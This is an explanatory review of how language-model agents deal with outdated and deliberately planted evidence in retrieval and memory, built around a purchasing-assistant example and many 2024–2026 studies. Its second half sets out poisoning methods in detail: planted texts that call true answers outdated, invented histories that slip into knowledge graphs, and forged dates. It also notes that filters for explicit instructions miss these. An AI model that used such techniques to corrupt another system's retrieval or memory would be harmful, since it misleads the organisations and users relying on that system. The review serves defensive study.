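# Outdated and Injected Evidence in Language-Model Agents: Deciding What to Keep and What to Discard

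## How agents collect evidence, and why old and false information are one problem

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how text continues, and its knowledge stops when that training ends. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a company database, and uses the result to choose its next call until it finishes the task. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Here, evidence means any text the agent relies on for a fact, whether it is a search result, a tool output, or a note the agent stored earlier. Evidence can go out of date, or it can be false from the start, possibly because someone wrote it to mislead the agent.

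The running example is a purchasing assistant that has stored a note that its company's supplier is A. Months later, while preparing an order, it opens a page that names B as the supplier, and the assistant must choose one of them for the order.

### How text reaches the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model facts from outside its training. A search component fetches documents for a question, and the model answers with those documents in its prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the method under that name. Its system split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned each passage *z* and each question *x* into a vector, or list of numbers, and gave the passage a probability proportional to exp(**d**(*z*)·**q**(*x*)), where the dot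 product is large when the two vectors point the same way. A second model then produced an answer from the question and the five or ten best passages. Replacing the document collection changed the answers without retraining, and Lewis and colleagues presented this as a way to keep a model current.

That score measures how well a passage matches a question and doesn't account for the passage's date or truth. For the question "who is the supplier?", an old page naming A, a recent page naming B and a page that a fraudster put up yesterday all score about the same. Mentioning a date in the question may not help, because vectors of this kind often encode expressions of time poorly, as *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) notes.

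An agent retrieves information repeatedly, and the results accumulate in its prompt. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), close to 329,000 tokens in all. Each result stays in the prompt for every later step unless something removes it. Developers limit the prompt's length by replacing the conversation with a summary or by deleting old tool results. They also let the agent write notes to a memory store, a set of records that remains after the session ends and that the agent searches later.

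All of this can separate a fact from its origin. The page naming A may no longer be in the prompt while the note "supplier: A" remains, perhaps without a date or a source. The note has then lost its provenance, the record of which source and channel an item came from and what the agent derived it from. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that even a summariser authorised to edit the store can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact.

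Counting pages does not help settle the matter either. If the company bought from A for ten years and switched last month, most pages about its supplier name A. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, describe this pattern in news about a Californian wildfire, where fewer articles covered the latest development than an earlier one. A prompt that holds both the current and the replaced value of a fact is contaminated, and counting pages will often favour the replaced value.

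### Four cases and two errors

Either name may be right or wrong independently of the other, which gives four cases.

| | The supplier is B: true | The supplier is B: false |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplier is A: still true** | The company buys from both. Keep A and add B. | False update. Keep A and reject B. |
| **The supplier is A: not true** | Genuine update. Retire A and use B. | The supplier is some third firm, C. Retire A, reject B and look further. |

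In the genuine update, the note about A is usually stale evidence, meaning it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. The proper way to retire it is supersession, which marks the old statement as replaced by the newer one about the same fact, so that the agent can still answer a question about last year's orders. A false update is planted or mistaken evidence that contradicts a correct older item and appears to update it. Deliberately placing such evidence for the agent to retrieve or store is called poisoning.

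Same-fact detection means deciding whether two statements give values for the same attribute of the same thing. If one statement says that A supplies bearings and another says that B supplies packaging, they do not conflict, and an agent that retires the first has damaged a good record. Mistakes in same-fact detection can also lead a model to use evidence that doesn't apply. In the wildfire example of Lee and colleagues, a model may take a figure of eight firefighters from reports on one fire and give it as the answer about another.

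An agent's old and new items can easily both be wrong. Suppose a company moves from A to B to C, and an agent that has recorded A finds the page about B only after the move to C. The page is "new" only in the sense that it reached the agent recently. Liu and colleagues include a related example in their collection of changing facts. The title of world's richest person passed from Elon Musk to Larry Ellison on 10 September 2025 and back to Musk on 11 September. If an agent has a note from August naming Musk and, a week after the change, finds an article from 10 September naming Ellison, its older item is correct and its newer one is out of date, though the article was correct when it was published.

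Two errors matter most in designing an agent. The agent can miss a genuine update and keep ordering from a firm that no longer delivers, or it can accept a false update and send the order, possibly with a payment, to a firm that has no contract. Studies of attacks usually also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. This rate can be lower than the share of false updates accepted, because an agent may store a false update and never act on it.

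### Two extreme rules

Under last-write-wins, the agent relies on whichever value it stored most recently, so it takes the later value, B. This means it accepts every update, whether genuine or false. Under the opposite rule, the agent never revises a stored fact, so it keeps the earlier value, A, and rejects every update.

Which rule does better depends on the share of contradicting pages that are genuine updates. If 90 of 100 are genuine, last-write-wins makes 10 mistakes and never revising makes 90; if only 10 are genuine, these numbers are reversed. The share depends partly on the hazard rate, the rate at which a fact of a given kind changes per unit of time. If firms of this sort change supplier every five years on average, the hazard rate is about 0.2 a year. The share also depends on how many false pages attackers plant, and an attacker who knows that an agent follows the newest item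 can plant as many as needed.

No cleverer use of arrival order escapes this. Write *F* for the share of false updates the agent accepts and *M* for the share of genuine updates it misses. A rule that knows only that B arrived after A must accept with some probability *p*, the same in both situations, so *F* = *p*, *M* = 1 − *p*, and the two errors always add up to 1. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, proved a more general version for rules that use two features: the time since anything last confirmed the old item, and the channel that delivered the new one. Against the worst attacker their assumptions permit,

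*F* + *M* ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ measures how far apart genuine and false updates remain on those two features after the attacker has imitated the genuine ones as closely as possible. It is 0 when the two look identical and 1 when they never overlap. At δ = 0.3, an agent that misses only 10% of genuine updates must accept at least 60% of the false ones.

A channel label may not push δ close to 1, even though attackers rarely control the user's own messages. Hossain and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker plants a sentence in a document and the user later pastes that passage into the conversation, so the sentence arrives with the user's label. Better rules therefore need information beyond the order of arrival and a coarse label, such as the longer history of the fact, an independent source, or an answer from a person the agent asks. For the purchasing assistant, that might be the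 signed contract or a call to the purchasing office.

The same study measured results close to both extremes. Its 480 simulated episodes tested user preferences, such as whether someone wants long or short answers. An assistant with no memory of the user followed none of the genuine changes, and no attacks on it succeeded. One that favoured recent items in its memory followed 85.7% of the genuine changes, but 51.6% of attacks succeeded. Filtering by provenance led the assistant to follow 74.1% of the genuine changes and reduced the attack success rate to 20.0%. Preferences are harder to handle than the supplier case in one way, because only the user can confirm a preference, whereas a supplier leaves contracts and invoices.

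Tests without bad evidence can hide the weakness of last-write-wins. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory store that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, then replaced its updating rule with last-write-wins on three conversations from LoCoMo, a test of memory over long dialogues. Accuracy did not fall, because ordinary conversation rarely contains contradictions from unreliable sources. On a test Singh built from contradictory and outdated statements, each with a reliability estimate, the probabilistic memory scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 67.

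### Four events that look alike

When the page naming B turns up, any of four things may have happened.

The note about A may be outdated because the company switched suppliers in June. In that case, the note was correct until then, and the orders the agent placed in the spring need no correction.

The note may instead have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the agent misread a table. In that case the spring orders are also in doubt, and so is every summary that drew on the note. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) gives an example from hospital records. An assistant extracts a medication from a pharmacy record and writes a summary, and the record system later withdraws the record because it was misfiled. The record was authentic, no attacker was involved, and every check passed at the time of writing. But the extracted claim and the summary stay in memory. If the assistant uses them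 to build a list for the next shift, that list can include a drug that belongs to another patient.

In the remaining two events, A is correct and the page is wrong. The page's author may have confused the company with another of a similar name, in which case the rest of the site may still be a good source. Or the page is an attack, in which case everything else from that source is suspect, including items the agent accepted months ago. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) assumes an adversary who can write to an agent's memory simply because the agent browses the web, calls tools whose output outsiders can influence, or shares storage with other agents. Attackers can also present such a page as a correction or a recent notice.

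The text may be identical in all four events, and the model's existing knowledge does little to distinguish them. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) computed a conflict score for each claim, which measures how much less probability a model assigned to the claim than to its own answer to the same question. Across three small models, the score separated lies about familiar facts from true statements about unfamiliar people fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true claim, so 0.5 is chance level. Between lies and genuine updates of familiar facts, it was only 0.53. The experiments concern claims trained into the model rather than claims held in a memory store, but the reason for the failure applies to both, since a lie about the supplier contradicts the old value as much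 as true news does.

### Where the two lines of research came from

Question-answering researchers came to the problem by studying facts that change. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had annotators review existing question sets and found that in some sets, up to 30% of the questions had answers that change over time. Even with an updated copy of Wikipedia, a retrieval system was about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had stayed the same. *StreamingQA* (2022) used questions tied to dates to test adaptation to new knowledge. *FreshLLMs* (2023) tested models without web access on questions whose answers keep changing, and models of every size did badly on current facts.

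Work on poisoning began at about the same time. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), Pan, Kan and colleagues altered Wikipedia passages to contradict the originals but still look realistic, then mixed them into a collection of a million real ones. When the altered passages targeted the test questions, the exact-match accuracy of the best of five systems fell from 62.3% to 29.5%. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) applied this kind of attack to RAG with large language models. With five texts planted per question among nearly 2.7 million clean ones, the models, which are now old, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

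Each line of research used tests in which the same side of a conflict was always right. Lee and colleagues, who continue the work on changing facts, require the model to prefer the most recent information whenever reports conflict, which rewards a system that always accepts the latest report. Pan and colleagues made every fake by altering a correct original, so a system that refused all later additions would have lost no correct information. *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included both misinformation and change over time as causes of conflicting evidence. But its main measure was how often a model kept its original answer, whatever the cause of the conflict, which does not show whether the model should have kept it.

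Most studies that treat discarding outdated and false evidence as a single decision date from 2026, and their vocabulary has not settled. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, use "poisoning" for authentic documents that have merely aged and that overturn answers a model would otherwise get right. Lin and colleagues compare their survey with twelve others and credit only three, all from 2026, with explicitly covering memory faults that involve no attacker. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) describes the same division in retrieval systems, where designers who work on freshness leave attackers out of their models and poisoning studies mostly use document collections that do not change. Hossain and colleagues had to build their own test because existing personalisation tests contained no attacks and existing attack tests assumed a user who never changed.

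## What outdated evidence does to answers and actions

Outdated evidence can lead an agent to a wrong answer even when nobody is trying to mislead it. This failure is easiest to observe when the prompt contains a single question and a few passages.

### One outdated passage in the prompt

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such questions from monthly copies of Wikipedia made between June and November 2024. A program listed the sentences that differed between consecutive copies, and a small language model removed edits that changed only the wording. A larger model then wrote a question from each remaining pair of sentences, with one current and one outdated answer. For the question "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", the June copy gives Lord de Mauley and the July copy gives Lord Ashton of Hyde. The experiments used 10,000 of the 96,124 questions in the collection.

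The prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and included instructions to give an up-to-date answer or reply "Unsure" if the model wasn't sure. The table gives the percentage of correct, unsure and wrong responses. The irrelevant passages are on a similar subject but do not contain the answer.

| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B: correct / unsure / wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct / unsure / wrong |
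|---|---|---|
| Current passage and two irrelevant ones | 93 / 3 / 4 | 77 / 19 / 4 |
| Current passage, outdated passage and one irrelevant one | 81 / 5 / 14 | 54 / 26 / 20 |
| Outdated passage and two irrelevant ones | 14 / 5 / 81 | 8 / 23 / 69 |
| No passages | 9 / 62 / 29 | 1 / 97 / 2 |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one more than tripled the larger model's wrong answers, even though the correct answer was still in the prompt. In the same comparison on 1,000 of the questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. All of these models date from 2024, and later results show that newer models are misled less often by outdated text.

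The last two rows show that outdated text can be worse than none. Without any passages, Llama 70B usually replied that it was unsure, but with the outdated passage it almost never did. That passage is on the right subject and gives a definite answer of the right kind. It is dated, but the model can't tell from a date last month that the fact has changed since. Irrelevant passages don't contain a competing answer, and increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 70B's score by less than half a percentage point. If a purchasing assistant has no record of a supplier, it has a reason to ask the purchasing office, but with an old record it can place the order without asking.

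Whether an outdated passage is worse than no passage depends on the scoring. Llama 70B gave slightly more correct answers with the outdated passage, so the passage would rank higher on a test that counted only correct answers. Ouyang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "unsure" and −1 for a wrong one, and on that scale the score was −67% with the outdated passage and −19% with no passage. A scale that penalises wrong answers is more realistic for an agent that spends money.

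The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and the better order depended on the model. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time with the current passage first and 75% with it last. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the order again.

Keeping the outdated passage out of the prompt would be better, but the search component could not do this reliably. The top five search results included the current version of a page for 87% of questions and an outdated version for 88%. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the rank of older documents, outdated versions still appeared for 50% of questions, and the share with the current version fell to 70%. Such a rule also lowers the rank of a page that has been correct since July, because it is older than a page edited in October.

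### When nobody announces the change

The two Wikipedia passages contradict each other directly. In conversation, an assistant often has to infer that something has changed. Someone who once told an assistant that they cycle to work every day may say months later that they have broken a leg, without mentioning the bike.

For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios of this kind with the help of language models and had people review each one. In half of them, the two remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle later sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another, as the broken leg does with the commute. They embedded each pair of remarks in 50 chat sessions totalling about 150,000 tokens, and no other session touches on the relevant fact.

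Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second assumes the old fact is true and asks for help, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither remark but depends on the new situation, such as asking how to get to the office tomorrow.

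The three kinds of query can produce different results in the same scenario. A user says they have been based in Seattle for the last few years, but in a later session they have settled in Austin and are arranging utilities there. Chao and colleagues tested this scenario with LightMem, a memory store, using GPT-4o-mini as the model. LightMem kept notes from both sessions and did not retire the Seattle note. The assistant answered the direct question correctly, saying that the user had moved to Austin. When the user asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, LightMem ranked the Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and the assistant began its answer with advice about Seattle. For the ordinary request, none of the 20 retrieved notes mentioned Austin, and the assistant again failed to account for the move.

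This was typical of LightMem. For questions that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, and the assistant still failed in 99% of those cases. Much of the trouble began when LightMem stored the new remark. It retrieved three notes for comparison, which included the old note in 60.5% of scenarios, but it judged that only 3.3% of those old notes needed an update. Both notes then stayed in the store, and nothing marked which one was current.

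The next table gives the percentage of questions each system passed. The first number in each pair is for changes to the same attribute, and the second is for changes that undermine a different attribute.

| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
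| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2%. When asked directly, it usually recognised that the old fact no longer held, but it accepted most questions that assumed the fact was still true. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the exact scores will be out of date. The gap between recognising a change and acting on it is still worth testing for, because direct questions alone will not reveal it.

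Chao and colleagues built the prototype CUPMEM to close this gap. It updates its notes when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. A language model extracts from each session what has changed about the user, and CUPMEM then looks for older notes that the change might affect, including notes on other subjects. For example, an injury leads it to check the notes about transport. It then keeps each affected note, marks it as stale, replaces it, or records that the current value is unknown. When a question arrives, only notes still marked as active can serve as current facts, and the system rejects a premise that rests on a stale note.

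With the same underlying model, CUPMEM raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Nearly all of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from questions that assume the old fact is still true. On ordinary requests, which are closest to an agent's usual work, CUPMEM did worse than Gemini. It also relies on a fixed list of ten areas of a person's life. Each scenario cost about $0.37 to run, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

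A more basic limit is that in *STALE*, as in earlier tests of changing facts, the later remark is always true. The scores therefore don't measure how many correct notes a system would discard after a false remark.

### A wrong tool result in the middle of a task

An agent that has read something wrong usually keeps working and may come across evidence that corrects the mistake. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) measured how often this happens. It started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, which each require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. It then replaced one tool output that the answer depended on and let the agent continue with working tools. The study covered 3,175 such runs, with three models and six kinds of replacement, including missing text, obviously irrelevant text and fluent but wrong text.

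The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the experimenters judged. In 54.8% of those runs, it did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in about 33% it recovered and acknowledged the problem. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant text but usually missed fluent wrong text, which is what an outdated page normally contains. The choice of model affected recovery more than anything else. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

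In a silent recovery, a later search may have supplied the right fact, or the model may have known the answer from its training, since the questions are about Wikipedia subjects. Either can happen without the agent noticing the error. A test that checks only final answers counts the run as a success, even though the wrong text is still in the prompt. If the agent then writes a summary to its memory store, the error can reappear in the next task, and nobody has learned that the tool returned bad data. For example, the purchasing assistant might order from B this time but keep the note naming A.

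The 87.5% also comes from conditions more favourable than real work. Each run began with a question the agent could already answer and included only one wrong output, followed by correct ones. An outdated company database, by contrast, will return the same old supplier every time the agent queries it.

*ToolGate* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about images, recording the answer an agent would have given just before and just after a single tool call. In 309 cases, the agent was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). A model judged which outputs were wrong, so the share is approximate.

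Agents can't avoid this by trusting all tools less. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the same readiness to revise that corrects a weakly held answer can overwrite a strongly held correct one. The damage was concentrated in cases where the model already had better support for its answer than the tool was likely to provide. Its proposed method protects the model's answer in these cases. That makes sense for facts that do not change, but when a fact has changed since training, the model's confident answer is often outdated, and protecting it would block the correction.

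### Where the failure arises

An agent's wrong answer can come from its search, its reading of the pages, or its reasoning about which page to rely on. Two 2026 studies tried to separate these causes.

Lee and colleagues, who gave the wildfire example, built their test from 15,354 news documents about 605 events. They tested open models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, none of them recent. Each model answered questions about a week of mixed news, first from the articles alone and then with an added list of key facts (people, places and results) sorted by event. If a model failed only because it couldn't find the right facts in a long prompt, the sorted list should have fixed the problem.

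Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on questions that required counting across events and by 7.8 points on questions about the order of events. Sorting the key facts by event helped. With the small model Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 80.3% from the articles alone, 85.3% with the key facts in an unsorted list, and 88.3% with the same facts sorted by event.

Even with the sorted facts, models had an error rate of 21% on questions about the current state of something. When asked to name the current Israeli deputy defence minister, one model was given four names and chose Avi Dichter, from an earlier event, instead of Eli Ben-Dahan. On questions about what was most recent, the sorted facts reduced accuracy by 3.7 points. The largest model had an error rate of only 4.3% on current-state questions, so much of this weakness seems to disappear with scale. The experiment gave models more help than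 a working agent would get, because Lee and colleagues prepared the facts in advance from complete information about each event.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested stronger models that searched the live web. They put 144 questions about fast-changing facts, drawn from three existing collections, to thirteen models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and open models from 8 to 235 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% of the questions correctly with search and 48.6% without.

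They then examined the failures of the two best models. For each failure, they checked whether the search had returned the information needed. They also gave the model only the correct pages and, if it succeeded, ran it again with the other pages added. At least one fault after retrieval appeared in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and in all of Gemini's. Faults in the search query or results appeared in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's. These shares add up to more than 100% because one failure can have both kinds of fault. Most often, the model could answer from the correct pages alone but went wrong when conflicting pages were added.

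Search quality still matters. The result for GPT-5.4 comes from using OpenAI's own search tool. With Tavily, a search service for AI systems, the same model got 41.0% right, which is worse than with no search. Reasoning over the results becomes the main weakness only once the search is good enough to return the current page.

Hu and colleagues also built a version with fixed pages so that they could vary what accompanied the correct ones. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the correct pages alone and 64.6% when outdated pages were present. Accuracy fell to 55.6%, through a failure of same-fact detection, when the mix also included pages (newer ones where possible) that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the question was about the whole world. Republished old pages and invented ones lowered accuracy further to 43.1%, and to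 34.0% when the prompt did not show where the pages came from.

In *HoH*, too, a system could pass by always choosing the newest passage, because nearly all the conflicting passages are older than the correct one. GPT-5.4-mini does rely on dates. Its accuracy fell by 7.3 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text. An attacker can exploit this reliance by putting a false date on a note.

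### Finding the fault behind a wrong answer

If the purchasing assistant orders from A a month after the company switched to B, an evaluator should first check whether the expected answer is up to date. Hu and colleagues reviewed apparent failures and found that some were errors in the answer key. Of those errors, 86% arose because the facts or the source pages had changed since someone wrote the key.

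If the answer really is wrong, you can check the log for any text that names B, including on pages you didn't expect to contain it. If there is none, the agent never fetched the current item, and you can tell why from its calls. It may have relied on its note and made no call, a failure that Soni, in *ToolFailBench*, separates from ignoring a result after a call. It may have searched for the wrong thing, for instance by putting last year's date in the query. Or the query may have been reasonable but the search tool returned only old pages, in which case rewriting the agent's instructions will probably not help.

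If B does appear in the log, rerunning the last step with only that page in the prompt tests whether the agent can read it. An agent that still gets the step wrong has trouble reading the page, perhaps because the supplier's name is in a table. If the agent gets it right, the next test is to put the other documents back. If the error returns, removing only the note about A shows whether the note caused it, and reordering the documents shows whether their order matters.

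The remaining possibility is that the agent accepted the new fact but didn't act on it. One can test this by asking the agent who the supplier is, with the same documents in the prompt. If it answers B although it ordered from A, the wording of the task may be the cause. An instruction to "reorder from A as usual" contains the old fact as a premise, and so may a plan the agent made before it found the new page. The problem may also lie in which notes the agent retrieved for the order. In the Seattle scenario, the agent answered the direct question correctly but retrieved no notes about Austin when given the ordinary request.

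All of these checks are worth running, even if the first one finds something. In the study by Hu and colleagues, at least a sixth of GPT-5.4's failures had faults both before and after retrieval, so repairing the search alone would have left those answers wrong. A single successful rerun is also weak evidence, because models vary from one run to the next. The logs of some correct answers are worth reading too, since an agent can recover from an outdated note without reporting it, leaving the note where it can be retrieved in the next task.

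## False updates: how attackers use a model's preference for recent information

An attacker who wants the purchasing assistant to order from B can publish a page that names B as the supplier. If the assistant also finds five pages naming A, they outnumber the false one. The attacker is more likely to succeed by announcing that the company switched from A to B last week. This false claim accounts for the five pages, which would all have been correct until the switch.

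### Why a falsehood works better as news

To estimate how much the attacker gains, suppose each page about the supplier is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A page names A with probability 0.9 if A is the supplier, and with probability at most 0.1 if B had been the supplier all along, since naming A would then be a mistake. Each page naming A therefore favours A over B by a factor of at least 9, and five such pages favour A by a factor of at least 9⁵, or about 59,000.

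Suppose instead the claim is that the company moved last week, and all five pages are older than that. Each page would name A with probability 0.9 whether or not the company moved, so the factor is 1, and it would still be 1 with fifty such pages. Only a page written after the supposed move can count against the claim, and the assistant may not have one.

Some facts can't change, such as who hosted a past tournament. For these, the attacker can claim that newly found records show the older pages to be wrong. If those pages all copied one mistaken source, five of them are little better evidence than one. Real corrections of this kind do happen, so an agent can't reject the claim automatically.

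Many models favour text that looks recent. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to rank 100 passages by their relevance to a search query. They then added invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the lowest, and asked again. Every model moved passages with newer dates up the list. The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved by 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected.

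A search tool that ranks by date has the same weakness built in. Ahmed and colleagues found that a ranking rule favouring recent documents reduced the harm from outdated ones by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. But an attacker can put any date on a planted page, and the benefit depends on reliable dates.

### One planted text per question

The 2024 attack *PoisonedRAG* planted five texts per question to outnumber the correct documents among the top results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five. They then designed CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. That text calls the correct answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the latest finding. One version uses fixed wording, and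 in the other a language model rewrites the claim as ordinary prose.

The tests covered 100 questions from each of three question sets. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches answered from 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded 85% to 97% of the time across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. *PoisonedRAG*, also limited to one text, succeeded 52% to 75% of the time. These models are now old, and they were instructed to answer from the retrieved documents, which helps any attack of this kind.

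Zhang and colleagues then tried to dilute the planted text by adding five correct texts per question to the collection and giving the model ten documents instead of five. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* fell from 69% to 14%. CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80% with the fixed wording and from 95% to 81% with the rewritten text.

The calculation above suggests why. A *PoisonedRAG* text simply gives a different answer, so each correct text counts against it. CorruptRAG's text says that many sources still give the old answer, and a reader would expect to find five more such sources if that were true. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but one could do so by adding correct texts dated after the supposed change and checking whether they lower the success rate further.

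Screening for hidden instructions didn't stop CorruptRAG either. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an attack that inserts instructions to give a particular answer. When a second model removed retrieved text containing explicit instructions, that attack's success rate fell from 85% to 6%, while CorruptRAG's stayed above 90% because its text makes a claim about the world and contains no instructions. Filtering for words like "outdated" or "latest" would probably fail too, since deleting them from the text lowered CorruptRAG's success rate by only a few percentage points.

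Some of the targeted facts could not have changed. After reading the planted text, GPT-4o-mini answered that Brazil, instead of Uruguay, hosted and won the first football World Cup. An agent that first estimates how likely a fact is to change could catch this kind of false update, unless the attacker presents it as a correction.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, put the false claim inside a story. Their planted text presents the correct answer as outdated, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly accept the new answer. In their example, Greg Wise played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but the planted text reports that newly catalogued studio contracts give the role to Hugh Grant.

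The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches. On the same models, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG reached 73% to 77%, 55% to 63% and 58% to 62%, respectively. The fixed-wording version reached 47% to 58% on Natural Questions, much lower than in the original study, so success rates from one test set-up may not carry over to another.

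The attack's lower success rate on MS MARCO seems to be due more to the search than to the model. A planted text appeared among the top five results for only 66% of those questions. If the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions, it must have worked in more than 90% of the cases where the search returned a planted text.

These results are weak evidence about large current models, because Lu and colleagues tested only small ones: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They tested no defences. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the attacks they compared may have been tested on different sets of questions. For Natural Questions, the collection held at most 127 genuine passages, so a planted text competed with few others in the search.

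### An invented history in a knowledge graph

Some systems turn documents into a knowledge graph before searching them. A language model extracts entities and relations, such as "the company buys from A", and joins them into a network. The system groups closely connected entities into communities and summarizes each one. The model that answers a question then receives parts of this graph instead of the original pages.

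In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary poisoning is much less effective against graph-based retrieval. An instruction to ignore other documents contains no meaningful entities or relations, so it never enters the graph. A bare false claim does enter the graph, but it forms a small cluster with few links to anything else, and the search ranks it low.

KEPo supplies the missing links by inventing a history. The planted text gives an invented earlier state, then the real fact, then the false one, which is given the date of the attack. In the supplier example, an attacker might write that the company once bought from C, later switched to A and has now switched to B. The true part about A links the planted text to the genuine pages about A, and the order of events makes B look like the current supplier.

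Chen and colleagues explain the effect with a measure called conditional perplexity:

C-PPL(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*)^(−1/|*Y*|)

Here *p*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that a model assigns to text *Y* after text *X*, and |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. A high score means that the tokens in *Y* are, on average, improbable. A flat contradiction of a known fact scores high. Chen and colleagues argue that a path leading from the known fact to the false one scores lower, because each step is plausible and the ending follows almost inevitably. However, part of this drop comes only from the added length. If the path is as long as the false claim, adding it doubles |*Y*|, which reduces the score to its square root even if the probability stays the same.

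Removing parts of the history gives better evidence. In one graph system, LightRAG, the full attack succeeded on 63.3% of questions about stories. This fell to 46.5% without the steps leading from the real fact to the false one, to 45.4% without the invented earlier history, and to 36.6% without either.

The next table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over three question sets. Local search looks for individual entities and relations that match the question, and global search looks for whole communities.

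| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 31.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 50.3 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 65.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

The invented history adds nothing in ordinary RAG, where the model reads the planted text directly, but it adds 7.5 to 18.1 percentage points over CorruptRAG in the graph systems. All the graph systems still resist the attack better than ordinary RAG, especially with a global search, because one planted text barely affects the summary of a large community.

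The choice of answering model made little difference to KEPo's success rate. In LightRAG's local search on the story questions, the rate was between 62.9% and 64.0% with Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Rewriting the question, telling the model to disregard instructions in retrieved text, and scanning for suspicious phrases are common defences, but each lowered KEPo's success rate in GraphRAG by less than one percentage point, and none checks whether the reported change took place.

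### A stored note with a newer date

These attacks combine several cues, including a recent date, an official-sounding source and a story about a change. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) varied such cues separately in *The Memory Trust Gap* to find which ones make a model follow an outdated note. They tested four Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 300 short scenarios. In each scenario, the model chooses one of three actions, so guessing scores about 33%.

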